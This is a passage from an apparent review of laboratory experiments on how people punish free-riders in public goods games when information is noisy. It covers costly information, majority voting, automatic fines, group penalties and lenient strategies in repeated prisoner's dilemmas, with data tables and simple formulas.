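People may punish on poor information because they have nothing better to go on. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, therefore let players buy better information. Their 240 subjects in Hamburg played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with a return of 0.4 and the one-to-three penalty. Free reports of the others' contributions were right only half the time, as in the noisiest Bonn condition. Before contributing, a player could pay for reports that were 75 percent accurate or, at twice the price, completely accurate. Complete accuracy cost 0.4 tokens a round in half the groups and 2 tokens in the rest. Players received 22 tokens a round and could contribute at most 20, so they could always buy complete accuracy and still contribute the maximum.

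The experimenters also varied whether players learned, before choosing their contributions, who had bought information. *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017), an earlier draft, describes the same 60 groups, so the two papers count as one experiment.

| Price of full accuracy | Purchases visible | Players buying, per round | Average contribution | Punishment points received | Net earnings |
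|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no | about 52% | 14.7 | 1.01 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | yes | about 59% | 15.3 | 0.76 | 27.9 |
| 2 | no | about 31% | 12.7 | 1.50 | 23.1 |
| 2 | yes | about 24% | 9.4 | 0.76 | 24.1 |

The shares of buyers are approximate because they assume that every buyer chose full accuracy, when a very small number chose 75 percent. Net earnings are calculated from the paper's estimates of efficiency. They would be 22 tokens if nobody contributed, punished or bought information, and 34 if everyone contributed everything and spent nothing on fines or information. Players bought more information if they had contributed more in the previous round, and after rounds in which contributions had varied widely.

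Buyers did most of the punishing. In a given round, 45 percent of players who had bought information fined somebody, compared with 14 percent of the others. Buyers also responded far more strongly to the reports. For each token by which a reported contribution fell short of their own, players with fully accurate reports assigned about 0.19 extra punishment points, roughly fourteen times as many as players who relied on the free reports. Information did not necessarily cause this difference, since people who already intended to punish had the most reason to buy.

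Accurate reports did not stop antisocial punishment either. Buyers fined some players who had contributed more than the buyers themselves, especially when information was expensive. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that some low contributors were retaliating against people they suspected of having fined them. Some fines on contributors in noisy experiments may therefore be deliberate, and better information would not prevent those fines.

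Groups with cheap information earned about 3.7 tokens more per player per round than groups with expensive information. The fees account for only about 0.3 tokens of this difference. Where purchases were private, more than half of the rest came from smaller losses to punishment. Groups with cheap information lost about 2 tokens less per player this way, counting both what punishers paid and what their targets lost. Where purchases were visible, almost all of the rest came from higher contributions.

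Information also has the features of a public good. The researchers estimated that groups in which everyone always bought full accuracy earned about 5 more tokens per player per round than groups in which nobody bought any. But within a group, players who bought more tended to earn less, because they paid for both the information and most of the fines. The comparison between groups may overstate the benefit, since groups chose how much to buy and cooperative people may have been more willing to pay.

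When players could see who had bought information, they contributed more if the others had bought more, which suggests that a purchase worked as a warning. Visibility did not increase purchases overall, although the 2017 draft had predicted that it would. The 2019 version instead predicts an increase when information is cheap and a possible decrease when it is expensive. The data already showed this pattern, so their weak statistical support for the new prediction is not an independent test of it.

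Every group in the experiment could both buy information and punish, so the experiment cannot show how much the option to buy helped. The earlier Bonn experiment offers a rough comparison. Bonn groups that had to rely on reports with 50 percent accuracy achieved about 10 percent of the possible gain from cooperation when they could punish and about 44 percent when they could not. The Hamburg groups achieved 39 to 49 percent with cheap information and 9 to 17 percent with expensive information. Cheap information may thus have prevented most of the losses that punishment causes under noise, without making groups much richer than they would have been with no punishment. The comparison probably understates what cheap information achieved, because the Hamburg game was twice as long and contributions without punishment usually decline over time.

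In a separate experiment, Goeschl and Jarke (2016), in *Second and third party punishment under costly monitoring*, let people choose between perfect information about another player's behaviour and none. When information cost money, both the people affected by the behaviour and outsiders punished less and distinguished less between cooperators and defectors, which weakened the incentive to cooperate. Their paper *The Demand for Mutual Monitoring*, apparently from the same project, reports that some people withheld punishment altogether.

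### Why people punish despite doubt

Punishers might neglect base rates, taking each accusation at face value regardless of how common free-riding is. In the experiments on standards of proof, however, punishers responded to the number of offenders when they knew it and to their own guesses when they did not, which is evidence against a general inability to use base rates. Neglect also cannot explain much of the punishment in Ambrus and Greiner's regular condition, where about 92 percent of accusations were true. It could have mattered more under strong punishment, where accusations were more than three times as likely to be false but players did not reliably assign fewer points for them. But players trying to deter free-riding might have behaved the same way.

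Deliberate deterrence makes a more exact prediction. Nicklisch and colleagues use a formula for the smallest fine that would deter a selfish player when reports are accurate with probability *λ* and otherwise show a random wrong number:

punishment points per token of reported shortfall = 4 / (21*λ* − 1)

To deter, a punisher should react to a given shortfall with 0.20 points when reports are fully accurate and about twice as much, 0.42 points, when they are right half the time, because the fine will then often miss its target. In the Bonn experiment, which used the same kind of reports and the same penalty, players instead reacted two-thirds less strongly to a shortfall when reports were that poor. They punished more often under noise, but did not distribute the fines in a way that would deter.

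The Hamburg purchases also suggest that punishers mainly dislike fining the wrong person, since almost everybody bought both steps in accuracy, from 50 to 75 percent and from 75 to 100 percent, or neither. Someone with that motive gains equally from each step and so should buy both or neither. A punisher who wants full contributions gains from accuracy because fining fewer contributors by mistake saves money. According to the model, if this punisher faces one potential free-rider, the first step saves about 1.4 tokens a round and the second only 0.7. If each step costs 1 token, the punisher should buy only the first.

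Nicklisch and colleagues conclude that the wish to avoid mistakes was an important motive, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Under the deterrence model, punishers who aim for full contributions should choose 75 percent accuracy only at the higher price, and only in groups split evenly between enforcers and selfish players. A simple liking for certainty would also lead people to buy everything or nothing. The model also seems to have been developed after the result, since the 2017 draft reported the all-or-nothing purchases but relied on informal hypotheses.

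Punishment in the last round is better evidence against pure deterrence, because it cannot influence anyone's later behaviour. In Hamburg, players did not punish less in the final round, and they bought more information than expected from the downward trend in purchases. Many of them evidently wanted to punish free-riders for its own sake. Anger could explain this, but people whose anger overrode their doubts would have little reason to pay for accurate reports. Players who did not buy information also rarely punished, although this is partly because those keenest to punish had bought it.

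The experiments cannot distinguish anger at free-riders from a calmer belief that free-riders deserve punishment, since either motive could lead someone to buy information and then punish in the last round. It would be easier to test how much base-rate neglect matters among peers. Experimenters would need to tell members of a public goods group the chance that each accusation is true, and see whether the members still impose fines when that chance is low.

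## Other ways to enforce cooperation under noise

In most of the experiments so far, each player decided alone whom to fine. Experimenters have also tried majority votes, central punishers, automatic fines, penalties on the whole group, rewards and talk. Voting and group penalties did better than individual punishment under noise, though neither has clearly made groups much richer than they are without any punishment. Giving one person the power to punish did not raise earnings.

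### When a vote filters errors

Suppose Ann belongs to a group of five and has contributed. Each of the other four receives a separate report about her, which wrongly shows no contribution one time in ten. If each of them acts alone, the chance that at least one has a reason to fine her is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If a penalty needs three of the four votes, at least three reports must go wrong in the same round:

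chance of a mistaken penalty = 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

That is about once in 270 rounds. If reports also miss one defection in ten, the vote would still catch most free-riders, because at least three of the four voters would correctly see a free-rider's defection 95 percent of the time.

Now suppose all four read the same public record. When the record is wrong about Ann, all four see the same error, so a group that votes according to the record penalises her in one round out of ten. Requiring a larger majority does not help, because the extra voters have no new information. The same problem arises with private reports if they all come from one faulty source.

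Voting on private reports also works less well as the reports become less accurate. If they are wrong 40 percent of the time for both contributors and free-riders, a three-quarters majority rule would penalise 18 percent of contributors and only 48 percent of free-riders.

### Majority votes and dictators

In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) tested voting with a public record, so the vote could not filter out errors. Their 480 subjects at the University of New South Wales played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, players could keep 50 points or contribute them. Each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every group member, so everyone earned 50 points if nobody contributed and 75 if everybody did. In half the groups, the record showed one in ten contributions as no contribution, as in their earlier experiment.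 This time, players kept the same identifying number throughout, so others could track each player's record across rounds.

Under individual punishment, a player could pay 5 points to take 15 from another. Under voting, a player was punished if at least three of the other four voted for it. The target then lost 60 points and each of the other four paid 5, regardless of how they had voted. Under dictator punishment, the computer randomly picked one of the other four for each player and applied that person's choice to all four. If all four wanted to punish someone, they paid 20 points in total and the target lost 60 under every rule.

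| Information | Who decides | Contribution | Punishment received | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | individuals | 23.3 | 6.0 | 53.7 |
| Accurate | majority | 36.8 | 2.4 | 65.2 |
| Accurate | random dictator | 27.6 | 10.6 | 49.6 |
| Noisy | individuals | 18.8 | 6.4 | 50.9 |
| Noisy | majority | 27.6 | 4.4 | 58.0 |
| Noisy | random dictator | 21.0 | 10.9 | 45.9 |

Under noise, groups that voted earned about 7 points a round more than groups with individual punishment (p = 0.003). Higher contributions account for 4.4 of those points, and lower losses to punishment account for the rest. Groups with dictators earned less than the 50 points they would have had by doing nothing. They also earned less than groups with individual punishment, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.177).

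Among groups that voted, noise still cut earnings by about 7 points a round (p = 0.005). Earnings fell less under the other two rules, perhaps because those groups had less cooperation to lose, and these smaller falls could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no groups without punishment, so it cannot show whether voting under noise is better than not punishing at all.

Ambrus and Greiner found that voting mainly prevented fines on players with good records. Voting can't have helped by filtering errors, because everyone saw the same record. Under noise, players with good records lost an average of 2.1 points a round to individual punishment but only 0.2 to votes. Players with bad records lost about the same under both rules, 8.4 and 8.6 points. A free-rider who wanted revenge could act alone under individual punishment but needed two allies under voting, and almost never found them.

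Players who actually contributed lost an average of 3.4 points a round to individual punishment and 2.0 to punishment by vote. Nine in ten of them had a correct record, so punishing those with correct records accounts for about 1.9 of the 3.4 points and 0.2 of the 2.0. The remaining losses, about 1.5 points with individual punishment and 1.8 with voting, come from false records. Voting therefore removed nearly all the punishment of contributors with correct records but did not reduce punishment caused by errors, as Ann's case would suggest. These figures are rough, since the overall fall from 3.4 to 2.0 is not significant when each group counts as one observation (p = 0.239).

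Voting also made people more willing to act against free-riders. Under noise, both contributors and non-contributors were more likely to vote against someone with a bad record than to fine that person individually. A deciding vote costs 5 points and takes 60 from the target, while an individual fine costs the same and takes only 15. A vote that fails costs nothing. Contributors seemed to resent votes less than individual fines. They tended to contribute less in the round after an individual fine, but not after a majority penalty.

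Dictators had the same leverage as a deciding voter, and contributors did not give less after being penalized by them either. Dictators still did badly, so the majority requirement was probably the most important part of the voting rule.

The evidence on voting to punish when information is accurate is mixed. Ambrus and Greiner cite Casari and Luini (2009), who found that fixed groups earned more when at least two members had to agree on a punishment. They also cite van Miltenburg and colleagues (2014), whose subjects changed partners every round and cooperated less with voting than with individual punishment. Requiring too large a majority could also protect free-riders, because the group might never agree to punish anyone.

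### One punisher for everyone

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) gave one randomly selected member the sole power to punish. According to *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017), contributors in that experiment received fewer fines than under individual punishment, but earnings were no higher, and noise reduced earnings under both rules. In the Sydney experiment, by contrast, contributors lost almost twice as much to dictators as to individual punishers. In neither experiment did concentrating the power to punish by itself make groups richer.

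People might do better if they could leave a bad punisher. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, put 330 people in Bonn into populations of ten citizens and one authority. The game lasted 32 rounds, and every four rounds each citizen chose between a group where the authority could punish, one where members could punish each other, and one without punishment. Before choosing, citizens saw the true average contributions and earnings in each group.

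Citizens had 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep, plus 3 for punishment, and each group shared 1.6 tokens for every token contributed. Without punishment, each citizen would earn 23 tokens if nobody contributed and 35 if everyone contributed fully. The authority earned the average of what its citizens made before punishment, so it gained from high contributions, while the citizens paid for the fines it imposed. Reports had the same three levels of accuracy as in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, but everyone in an institution saw the same report about a given citizen.

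| Accuracy of reports | Institution | Contribution | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | individual punishment | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| 100% | authority | 14.4 | 29.2 |
| 100% | no punishment | 5.8 | 26.1 |
| 90% | individual punishment | 16.6 | 28.8 |
| 90% | authority | 14.8 | 27.9 |
| 90% | no punishment | 4.7 | 25.5 |
| 50% | individual punishment | 9.8 | 25.9 |
| 50% | authority | 9.0 | 25.7 |
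| 50% | no punishment | 4.0 | 25.4 |

When reports were accurate, individual punishment was the most popular choice. At 90 percent accuracy, individual punishment, the authority and no punishment attracted similar numbers, with the authority slightly ahead. At 50 percent accuracy, most people preferred no punishment. Because citizens chose their institution, differences in earnings may also reflect who chose each one. Under noise, the differences in contributions and earnings between individual punishment and the authority could have been due to chance.

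An authority's popularity depended on whom it punished. Nicklisch and colleagues called an authority good if it punished citizens with above-average reports less often than individual punishers in the same population. With 90 percent accuracy, four of the ten authorities were good, and by the end they had attracted more citizens than either alternative. The other six attracted few. The researchers rated authorities on the first 28 rounds and compared where citizens chose to spend the last four, so those choices could not have affected the rating. But the comparison rests on ten populations, and across all three levels of accuracy the difference between good and bad authorities falls just short of significance (p = 0.064).

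The best authority would still have struggled with the worst reports. In a group of *c* citizens with reports of accuracy *λ*, the smallest fine that makes a selfish citizen contribute is

punishment points per token of reported shortfall = (10*c* − 16) / (3*c* × (11*λ* − 1))

In a group of five, the rule requires the authority to assign 4.5 points to someone who should have contributed 20 tokens but is reported to have contributed nothing, if reports are always accurate. This rises to 5.1 points at 90 percent accuracy and 10.1 at 50 percent. If everyone contributed fully and the authority followed this rule, mistaken fines and the cost of imposing them would take about 1.1 tokens a round from each citizen at 90 percent accuracy. At 50 percent, they would take about 11 of the 12 tokens gained from cooperation. Participants acting as authorities came close to the rule when reports were at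 least 90 percent accurate. At 50 percent, they fined much less than it requires and hardly distinguished between high and low reported contributions.

### Automatic fines

Fines can also be imposed by a computer following a fixed rule, which keeps anger, mercy and revenge out of the decision. Markussen and colleagues compared such automatic fines with individual punishment among 235 students in Hangzhou. The students played in groups of five, with an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, and contributions were again all or nothing. The automatic system took 16 tokens from anyone recorded as not contributing, and running it cost every member 3 tokens a round. Under individual punishment, a member could pay 1 token to take 4 from another member. When information was noisy, one record in ten was wrong, showing a contributor as a non-contributor or the reverse.

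The automatic fine was just large enough to deter. A player who keeps the 20 tokens gains 12. The extra fine that player can expect, compared with a contributor, is

expected difference in fines = fine × (1 − false accusation rate − missed defection rate)

With a fine of 16 tokens and both error rates at 10 percent, the expected fine is 12.8 tokens higher for defecting than for contributing, so contributing leaves a player 0.8 tokens better off. If both error rates were above 12.5 percent, contributing would no longer pay. False accusations and missed defections weaken deterrence equally in this formula. Ambrus and Greiner report that in an experiment on automatic fines by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), both errors reduced cooperation about equally, but subjects who had a choice disliked false accusations more.

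The Hangzhou groups played four rounds without punishment, four with individual punishment and four with automatic fines. They then voted four times, each time choosing one of the two punishment systems for the next four rounds. The averages below cover all the rounds played under each system.

| Where the noise was | Individual: contribution | Individual: net earnings | Automatic: contribution | Automatic: net earnings | Votes won by automatic fines |
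|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7 | 33.9 | 18.8 | 34.8 | about 50% |
| Individual punishment only | 10.7 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 35.7 | over 90% |
| Automatic fines only | 17.1 | 33.4 | 18.0 | 32.1 | about 30% |
| Both | 13.2 | 27.9 | 17.0 | 30.5 | about 70% |

Noise reduced earnings by about 12 percent under automatic fines and 20 percent under individual punishment. Some players kept their money under noisy automatic fines even though contributing paid slightly better. Markussen and colleagues suggest that these players had trouble working out the best choice, which is plausible because contributing gained them less than one extra token a round.

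Under individual punishment, noise had a different effect in Hangzhou than in Bonn and Sydney. Players punished free-riders less, giving them an average of 2.1 points instead of 3.0, and contributors more, giving them 0.4 points instead of 0.2. The expected loss from free-riding therefore fell from 11.2 tokens to 6.8, well below the 12 tokens a player gained by free-riding. Part of this shift occurred because noise gave some free-riders good records. But players also reacted less strongly to bad records, at least in the rounds when they had to use individual punishment. The finding that people punish more when their information gets worse therefore doesn't hold everywhere.

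Groups did not clearly earn more with automatic fines than with no punishment. They earned between 31.0 and 33.4 tokens a round in their first four rounds, when nobody could punish, and between 30.5 and 32.1 with noisy automatic fines. The difference is not significant (p = 0.31). The comparison probably overstates how well groups do without punishment, because most members had stopped contributing by the fourth round and earnings would have continued to fall.

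Past earnings explain only about half of the effect of noise on the votes. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people prefer a mistaken fine from an impersonal rule to one from another member, and that they want to avoid deciding whether to fine someone who may be innocent. They did not test these motives directly. The swing towards automatic fines when both systems were noisy is also uncertain, since the overall difference from the groups with no noise could be due to chance (p = 0.33). A parallel experiment, in which 240 students could contribute any whole number of tokens, found a similar swing that was significant in the last two votes.

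### Penalties on the whole group

If group members can see the group's total but not who caused a shortfall, they can agree to punish everyone when the total is too low. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this with students at the University of Essex. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, describe the same design and appear to report the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

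Groups of four stayed together for 50 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and another 10 that they could not contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to every group member, so everyone earned 30 if nobody contributed and 50 if everybody contributed all 20. Players received separate private reports about each other that were right 60 percent of the time, but they always learned the true total.

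Individual punishment can hardly sustain cooperation when reports are this inaccurate. Each fine took 15 tokens and cost the punisher 5. If all three of the others fined every bad report, a contributor would expect to lose 18 tokens and a free-rider 27. The extra 9 tokens in fines would be less than the 10 gained by free-riding. Mistaken fines, including the cost of imposing them, would cost each contributor 24 tokens a round, more than the 20 that cooperation brings. If everyone contributed, the group could avoid these fines by checking the total, which would show that every bad report was false, but most groups never cooperated that reliably.

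Under the group penalty, each player said, before deciding whether to contribute, whether everyone should lose 20 tokens if anybody failed to contribute. The computer chose one player's answer at random and announced whether the penalty would apply. If it applied and the other three contributed, a player earned 50 tokens by contributing and 40 by keeping their tokens. If it applied and someone else didn't contribute, everyone lost the 20 tokens anyway, so a player earned 10 more by keeping their tokens. When the penalty applies, selfish players should therefore contribute their tokens if they expect everyone else to, and otherwise keep them.

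| Rule | Players contributing, all rounds | Players contributing, last ten rounds | Net earnings, all rounds | Net earnings, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 50% | 34% | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Individual punishment | 41% | 29% | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Optional group penalty, set in advance | 61% | 62% | 38.8 | 40.0 |

Groups that could impose a group penalty earned clearly more than groups with individual punishment, but over the whole experiment they earned slightly less than groups that could not punish. They overtook the groups without punishment only late in the experiment, and their lead of about 3 tokens in the last ten rounds is significant only at the 10 percent level. The comparison is not very precise because only eight groups played without punishment.

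The random draw provides better evidence on contributions, because it separates the effect of the penalty from differences between groups that want one and groups that don't. When two of the four members wanted the penalty, 76 percent of players contributed if the draw imposed it and 43 percent if it did not. When three wanted it, the shares were 92 and 56 percent. When only one did, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

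The earnings Mengel and colleagues report for these comparisons are less reliable because they do not match the contribution rates. In rounds without a penalty, average earnings should be 30 tokens plus 20 times the share of players who contributed. Where two members had wanted the penalty, this comes to 38.6 tokens, but the reported figure is 34.6.

Setting the penalty in advance was essential. When a randomly chosen player decided whether to punish everyone after seeing the total, contributions were no higher than with individual punishment. By then the money was already in the fund, and a player who punished everyone also lost 20 tokens. Committing in advance to fines on individuals raised contributions, but so many of the fines fell on contributors that earnings did not clearly improve.

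Mengel and colleagues also tried individual fines that took 30 tokens instead of 15, following the strong punishment in the earlier Sydney experiment. Contributions rose, but players earned only about half as much as with ordinary punishment or no punishment. Strong punishment had worked better in Sydney, where only one contribution in ten looked like free-riding, compared with four in ten at Essex. Only six groups played with the 30-token fines, though the fall in earnings was very large. Duell and colleagues add that ordinary individual punishment solved the free-rider problem in further groups with more accurate reports.

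A group penalty also has weaknesses. One stubborn free-rider can cost everybody 20 tokens a round, and the rule only works well if the total is accurate. If a fully cooperative group's total looked too low in one round out of ten, each member would lose an average of 2 tokens a round. Members may also need to choose the penalty themselves. Mengel and colleagues cite an experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) in which the experimenters imposed a group target. Effort rose at first but ended no higher than without the target.

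### Rewards and talk

Players could also pay to reward good records instead of fining bad ones. *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*, published in *Management Science*, states its main finding in its title. An example suggests why rewards might cope well with errors. Suppose one contribution in ten looks like free-riding and there are no other errors. A bonus of 10 tokens for each good record and a fine of 10 for each bad one then create the same incentive to contribute, since either leaves contributors 9 tokens better off than free-riders on average. But a mistaken fine destroys money and may provoke the person fined, whereas a mistake under the bonus only leaves a contributor without an extra payment.

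The drawback of bonuses is that a cooperating group has to keep paying them, while it rarely needs to fine anyone if its records are accurate. If a bonus only moves money from one member to another, the group loses nothing, but selfish members still have no reason to pay it.

Communication could help group members agree in advance how to respond to a report of low contribution, and it could let a misreported contributor explain. Duell and colleagues cite Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) and Balliet (2010) as finding that individual punishment works best when people can communicate beforehand. This does not establish that communication works when players see false reports, since a free-rider would offer the same excuse as an honest contributor.

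Cason and Khan (1999) studied another kind of imperfect monitoring. In some of their groups, players saw each other's contributions only once every six rounds, and Markussen and colleagues report that this delay did not reduce cooperation. The information was accurate when it arrived, so players did not have to decide whether to believe an accusation.

### Comparing the methods

The games had different stakes, so we again express earnings under noise as a share of the possible gain from cooperation. A negative share means that a group earned less than it would have by doing nothing.

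| Method | Errors in reports | With this method | With individual punishment | With no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10%, false accusations only | 32% | 4% | not tested |
| Random dictator | 10%, false accusations only | −16% | 4% | not tested |
| Authority that citizens can leave | 10%, random wrong amounts | 41% | 48% | 21% |
| Authority that citizens can leave | 50%, random wrong amounts | 22% | 24% | 20% |
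| Automatic fines | 10%, both directions | 52–60% | 27–40% | 55–67% (first four rounds) |
| Optional group penalty, all rounds | 40%, both directions, but accurate total | 44% | 17% | 50% |
| Optional group penalty, last ten rounds | 40%, both directions, but accurate total | 50% | 17% | 34% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the games also differed in length, group size and the price of punishing. Within each experiment, voting, automatic fines and group penalties all did better than individual punishment under noise. Only the group penalty was compared fairly with no punishment over a long game, and its advantage there appeared late and is uncertain. The authority looks better than no punishment at 90 percent accuracy, but participants chose which of the two to join.

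The methods also suit different problems. A majority vote protects contributors from spiteful members, and from errors too if each voter has separate information. Automatic fines make punishment predictable, but they deter only if error rates are low enough. A group penalty works even when no one knows who defected, if the total is accurate and members commit to the penalty before they contribute.

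The evidence on voting under noise and on group penalties comes from one experiment each, and the evidence for rewards comes from one paper. None of the results described here directly supports letting players talk. The evidence on automatic fines comes mainly from two experiments by overlapping teams. The finding with the broadest support, from three experiments, is that a central punisher does not raise earnings on its own. None of the experiments let players with separate private reports vote on whom to punish, although voting should filter errors best in that setting.

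## Leniency and forgiveness when actions go wrong by accident

Players can also respond to a defection by withdrawing their own cooperation for a while, without fining anybody. The best evidence on how quickly they should do this under noise comes from games with only two players. The main study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), uses implementation noise, which means that players' moves are sometimes changed by accident. People in the study usually overlooked a partner's first defection if cooperation was valuable enough. The highest-earning strategies in use were also lenient, though they earned only slightly more than tit-for-tat.

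### How one accident sets off retaliation

Suppose Ann and Ben play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can cooperate by paying 2 points to give the other 8. Each earns 6 points in a round if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. Both play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. In round 2, Ann tries to cooperate but the game carries out a defection. The last two columns show the same accident when both play tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after the other player has defected twice in a row.

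| Round | Tit-for-tat: moves (Ann, Ben) | Points | Tit-for-two-tats: moves (Ann, Ben) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 | cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 2 | defect (accident), cooperate | 8, −2 | defect (accident), cooperate | 8, −2 |
| 3 | cooperate, defect | −2, 8 | cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 4 | defect, cooperate | 8, −2 | cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 5 | cooperate, defect | −2, 8 | cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 |

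Under tit-for-tat, Ben responds in round 3 by copying Ann's accidental defection, while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and keep alternating, so each earns an average of 3 points a round instead of 6. Only another accident can stop this, and it may make things worse. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both players defect in every round until the next accident. In a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players average 3 points a round however rare the accidents are, because they spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves.

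Under tit-for-two-tats, Ben loses 8 points once and cooperation continues. If one intended move in eight goes wrong, a partner who always means to cooperate will provoke a tit-for-tat player in 12.5 percent of rounds. Provoking a tit-for-two-tats player takes two accidents in a row, and the probability of that is 1/8 × 1/8, or about 1.6 percent.

Retaliating against a tit-for-tat player can also be a bad deal for the person who retaliates. With the same error rate and a 7/8 chance of another round, a cooperative move raises the chance that a tit-for-tat partner cooperates next time from 1/8 to 7/8, so

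expected return on a cooperative move = benefit × (7/8 − 1/8) × 7/8 = 0.656 × benefit

If the benefit is 8 points, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player costs 2 points and returns 5.25 on average. This holds even if the partner has just defected, because tit-for-tat responds only to the last move. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to cooperate every time. If the benefit is only 3 points, the expected return is 1.97, slightly less than the cost, and the best reply is to defect every time.

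### How leniency invites exploitation

A player who knows their opponent plays tit-for-two-tats can defect every other round without provoking retaliation. Leaving errors aside, this player alternates between 8 and 6 points, an average of 7, while the lenient player alternates between −2 and 6, an average of 2. Defecting every other round against tit-for-tat earns an average of only 3, because each defection is met with a defection in return.

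Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, even with errors, alternating in this way against tit-for-two-tats earns more than playing tit-for-two-tats in all the payoff conditions they tested. A population in which everyone is this lenient is therefore open to exploiters, so whether leniency is profitable depends partly on how other people actually play. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that noise makes forgiveness valuable, but that forgiveness fails if cooperation is worth too little or if exploiters already dominate the population.

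### What people did when moves went wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues ran their experiment with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each person took part in one condition and played a series of games, usually about ten, with a new partner each time. After every round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the condition.

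In the four main conditions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Two further conditions both used the largest benefit, but one had an error rate of 1/16 and the other had no errors. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. The results below come from each person's last four games, when players had some experience.

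| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | People | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
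| 4 | none | 48 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The sixth column shows leniency and the last shows forgiveness. The paper's text gives leniency at the lowest ratio as 17 percent, but its table and a later paper by the same researchers both give 29 percent.

At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. At the higher ratios, selfish players can sustain cooperation, and people cooperated much more and were far more lenient. Raising the ratio from 2.5 to 4 made no further difference to cooperation or leniency.

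In the noisy conditions where cooperation was an equilibrium, people cooperated after 63 to 77 percent of first defections, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without noise. The fairest comparison is the 42 percent from the error-free condition in the table, because the lower range also includes two earlier experiments with different payoffs and shorter games. Leniency was clearly higher than 42 percent at an error rate of 1/16 (p = 0.001), but the difference at 1/8 was borderline (p = 0.052).

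An error rate of 1/16 did not reduce cooperation, whereas 1/8 reduced it by about 19 percentage points. Players were also somewhat more lenient toward their partners at the lower error rate, even though accidents were rarer. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. Perhaps fewer players always defected in that condition, which made leniency safer.

Many players wrote afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. Generosity does not seem to explain their leniency. Players who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task at the end of the session were no more lenient in the games.

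### Inferring strategies from moves

Two people can make the same moves for different reasons, so the researchers had to infer strategies statistically. They drew up a list of 20, some from theory and others from what players said they had done. Each strategy prescribes a move for every situation, and the researchers could compare those prescriptions with the moves a person intended. They assumed that each person followed one strategy throughout the last four games but sometimes made a mistake in choosing, in addition to the computer's errors. If *m* is the chance of such a mistake and a strategy matches *k* of a person's *n* choices, then

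likelihood of the choices under that strategy = (1 − *m*)ᵏ × *m*ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a partner cooperates, defects and then cooperates twice, and the player cooperates in all four rounds. Tit-for-two-tats matches all four choices. Tit-for-tat matches three, because it prescribes a defection in round 3. If people make mistakes 10 percent of the time, these choices are nine times as likely under tit-for-two-tats as under tit-for-tat. The researchers then looked for the mix of strategies that made the full set of players' choices most likely.

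In tests on simulated players with known strategies, the estimated share of players using each strategy was close to the true share. The method can still miss strategies that fewer than about 5 percent of people use. Errors help identify strategies, because a pair who cooperate in every round never show how they would respond to a defection.

Eleven of the 20 strategies had a share reliably above zero in at least one of the four main conditions. The estimated shares, in percent, were:

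| Strategy | Ratio 1.5, errors 1/8 | Ratio 2, errors 1/8 | Ratio 2.5, errors 1/8 | Ratio 4, errors 1/8 | Ratio 4, errors 1/16 | Ratio 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat with two rounds of retaliation | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats with two rounds of retaliation | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
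| Tit-for-three-tats | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| Grim: defect for good after one defection | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Grim after two rounds in a row with a defection | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Grim after three rounds in a row with a defection | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 7 |
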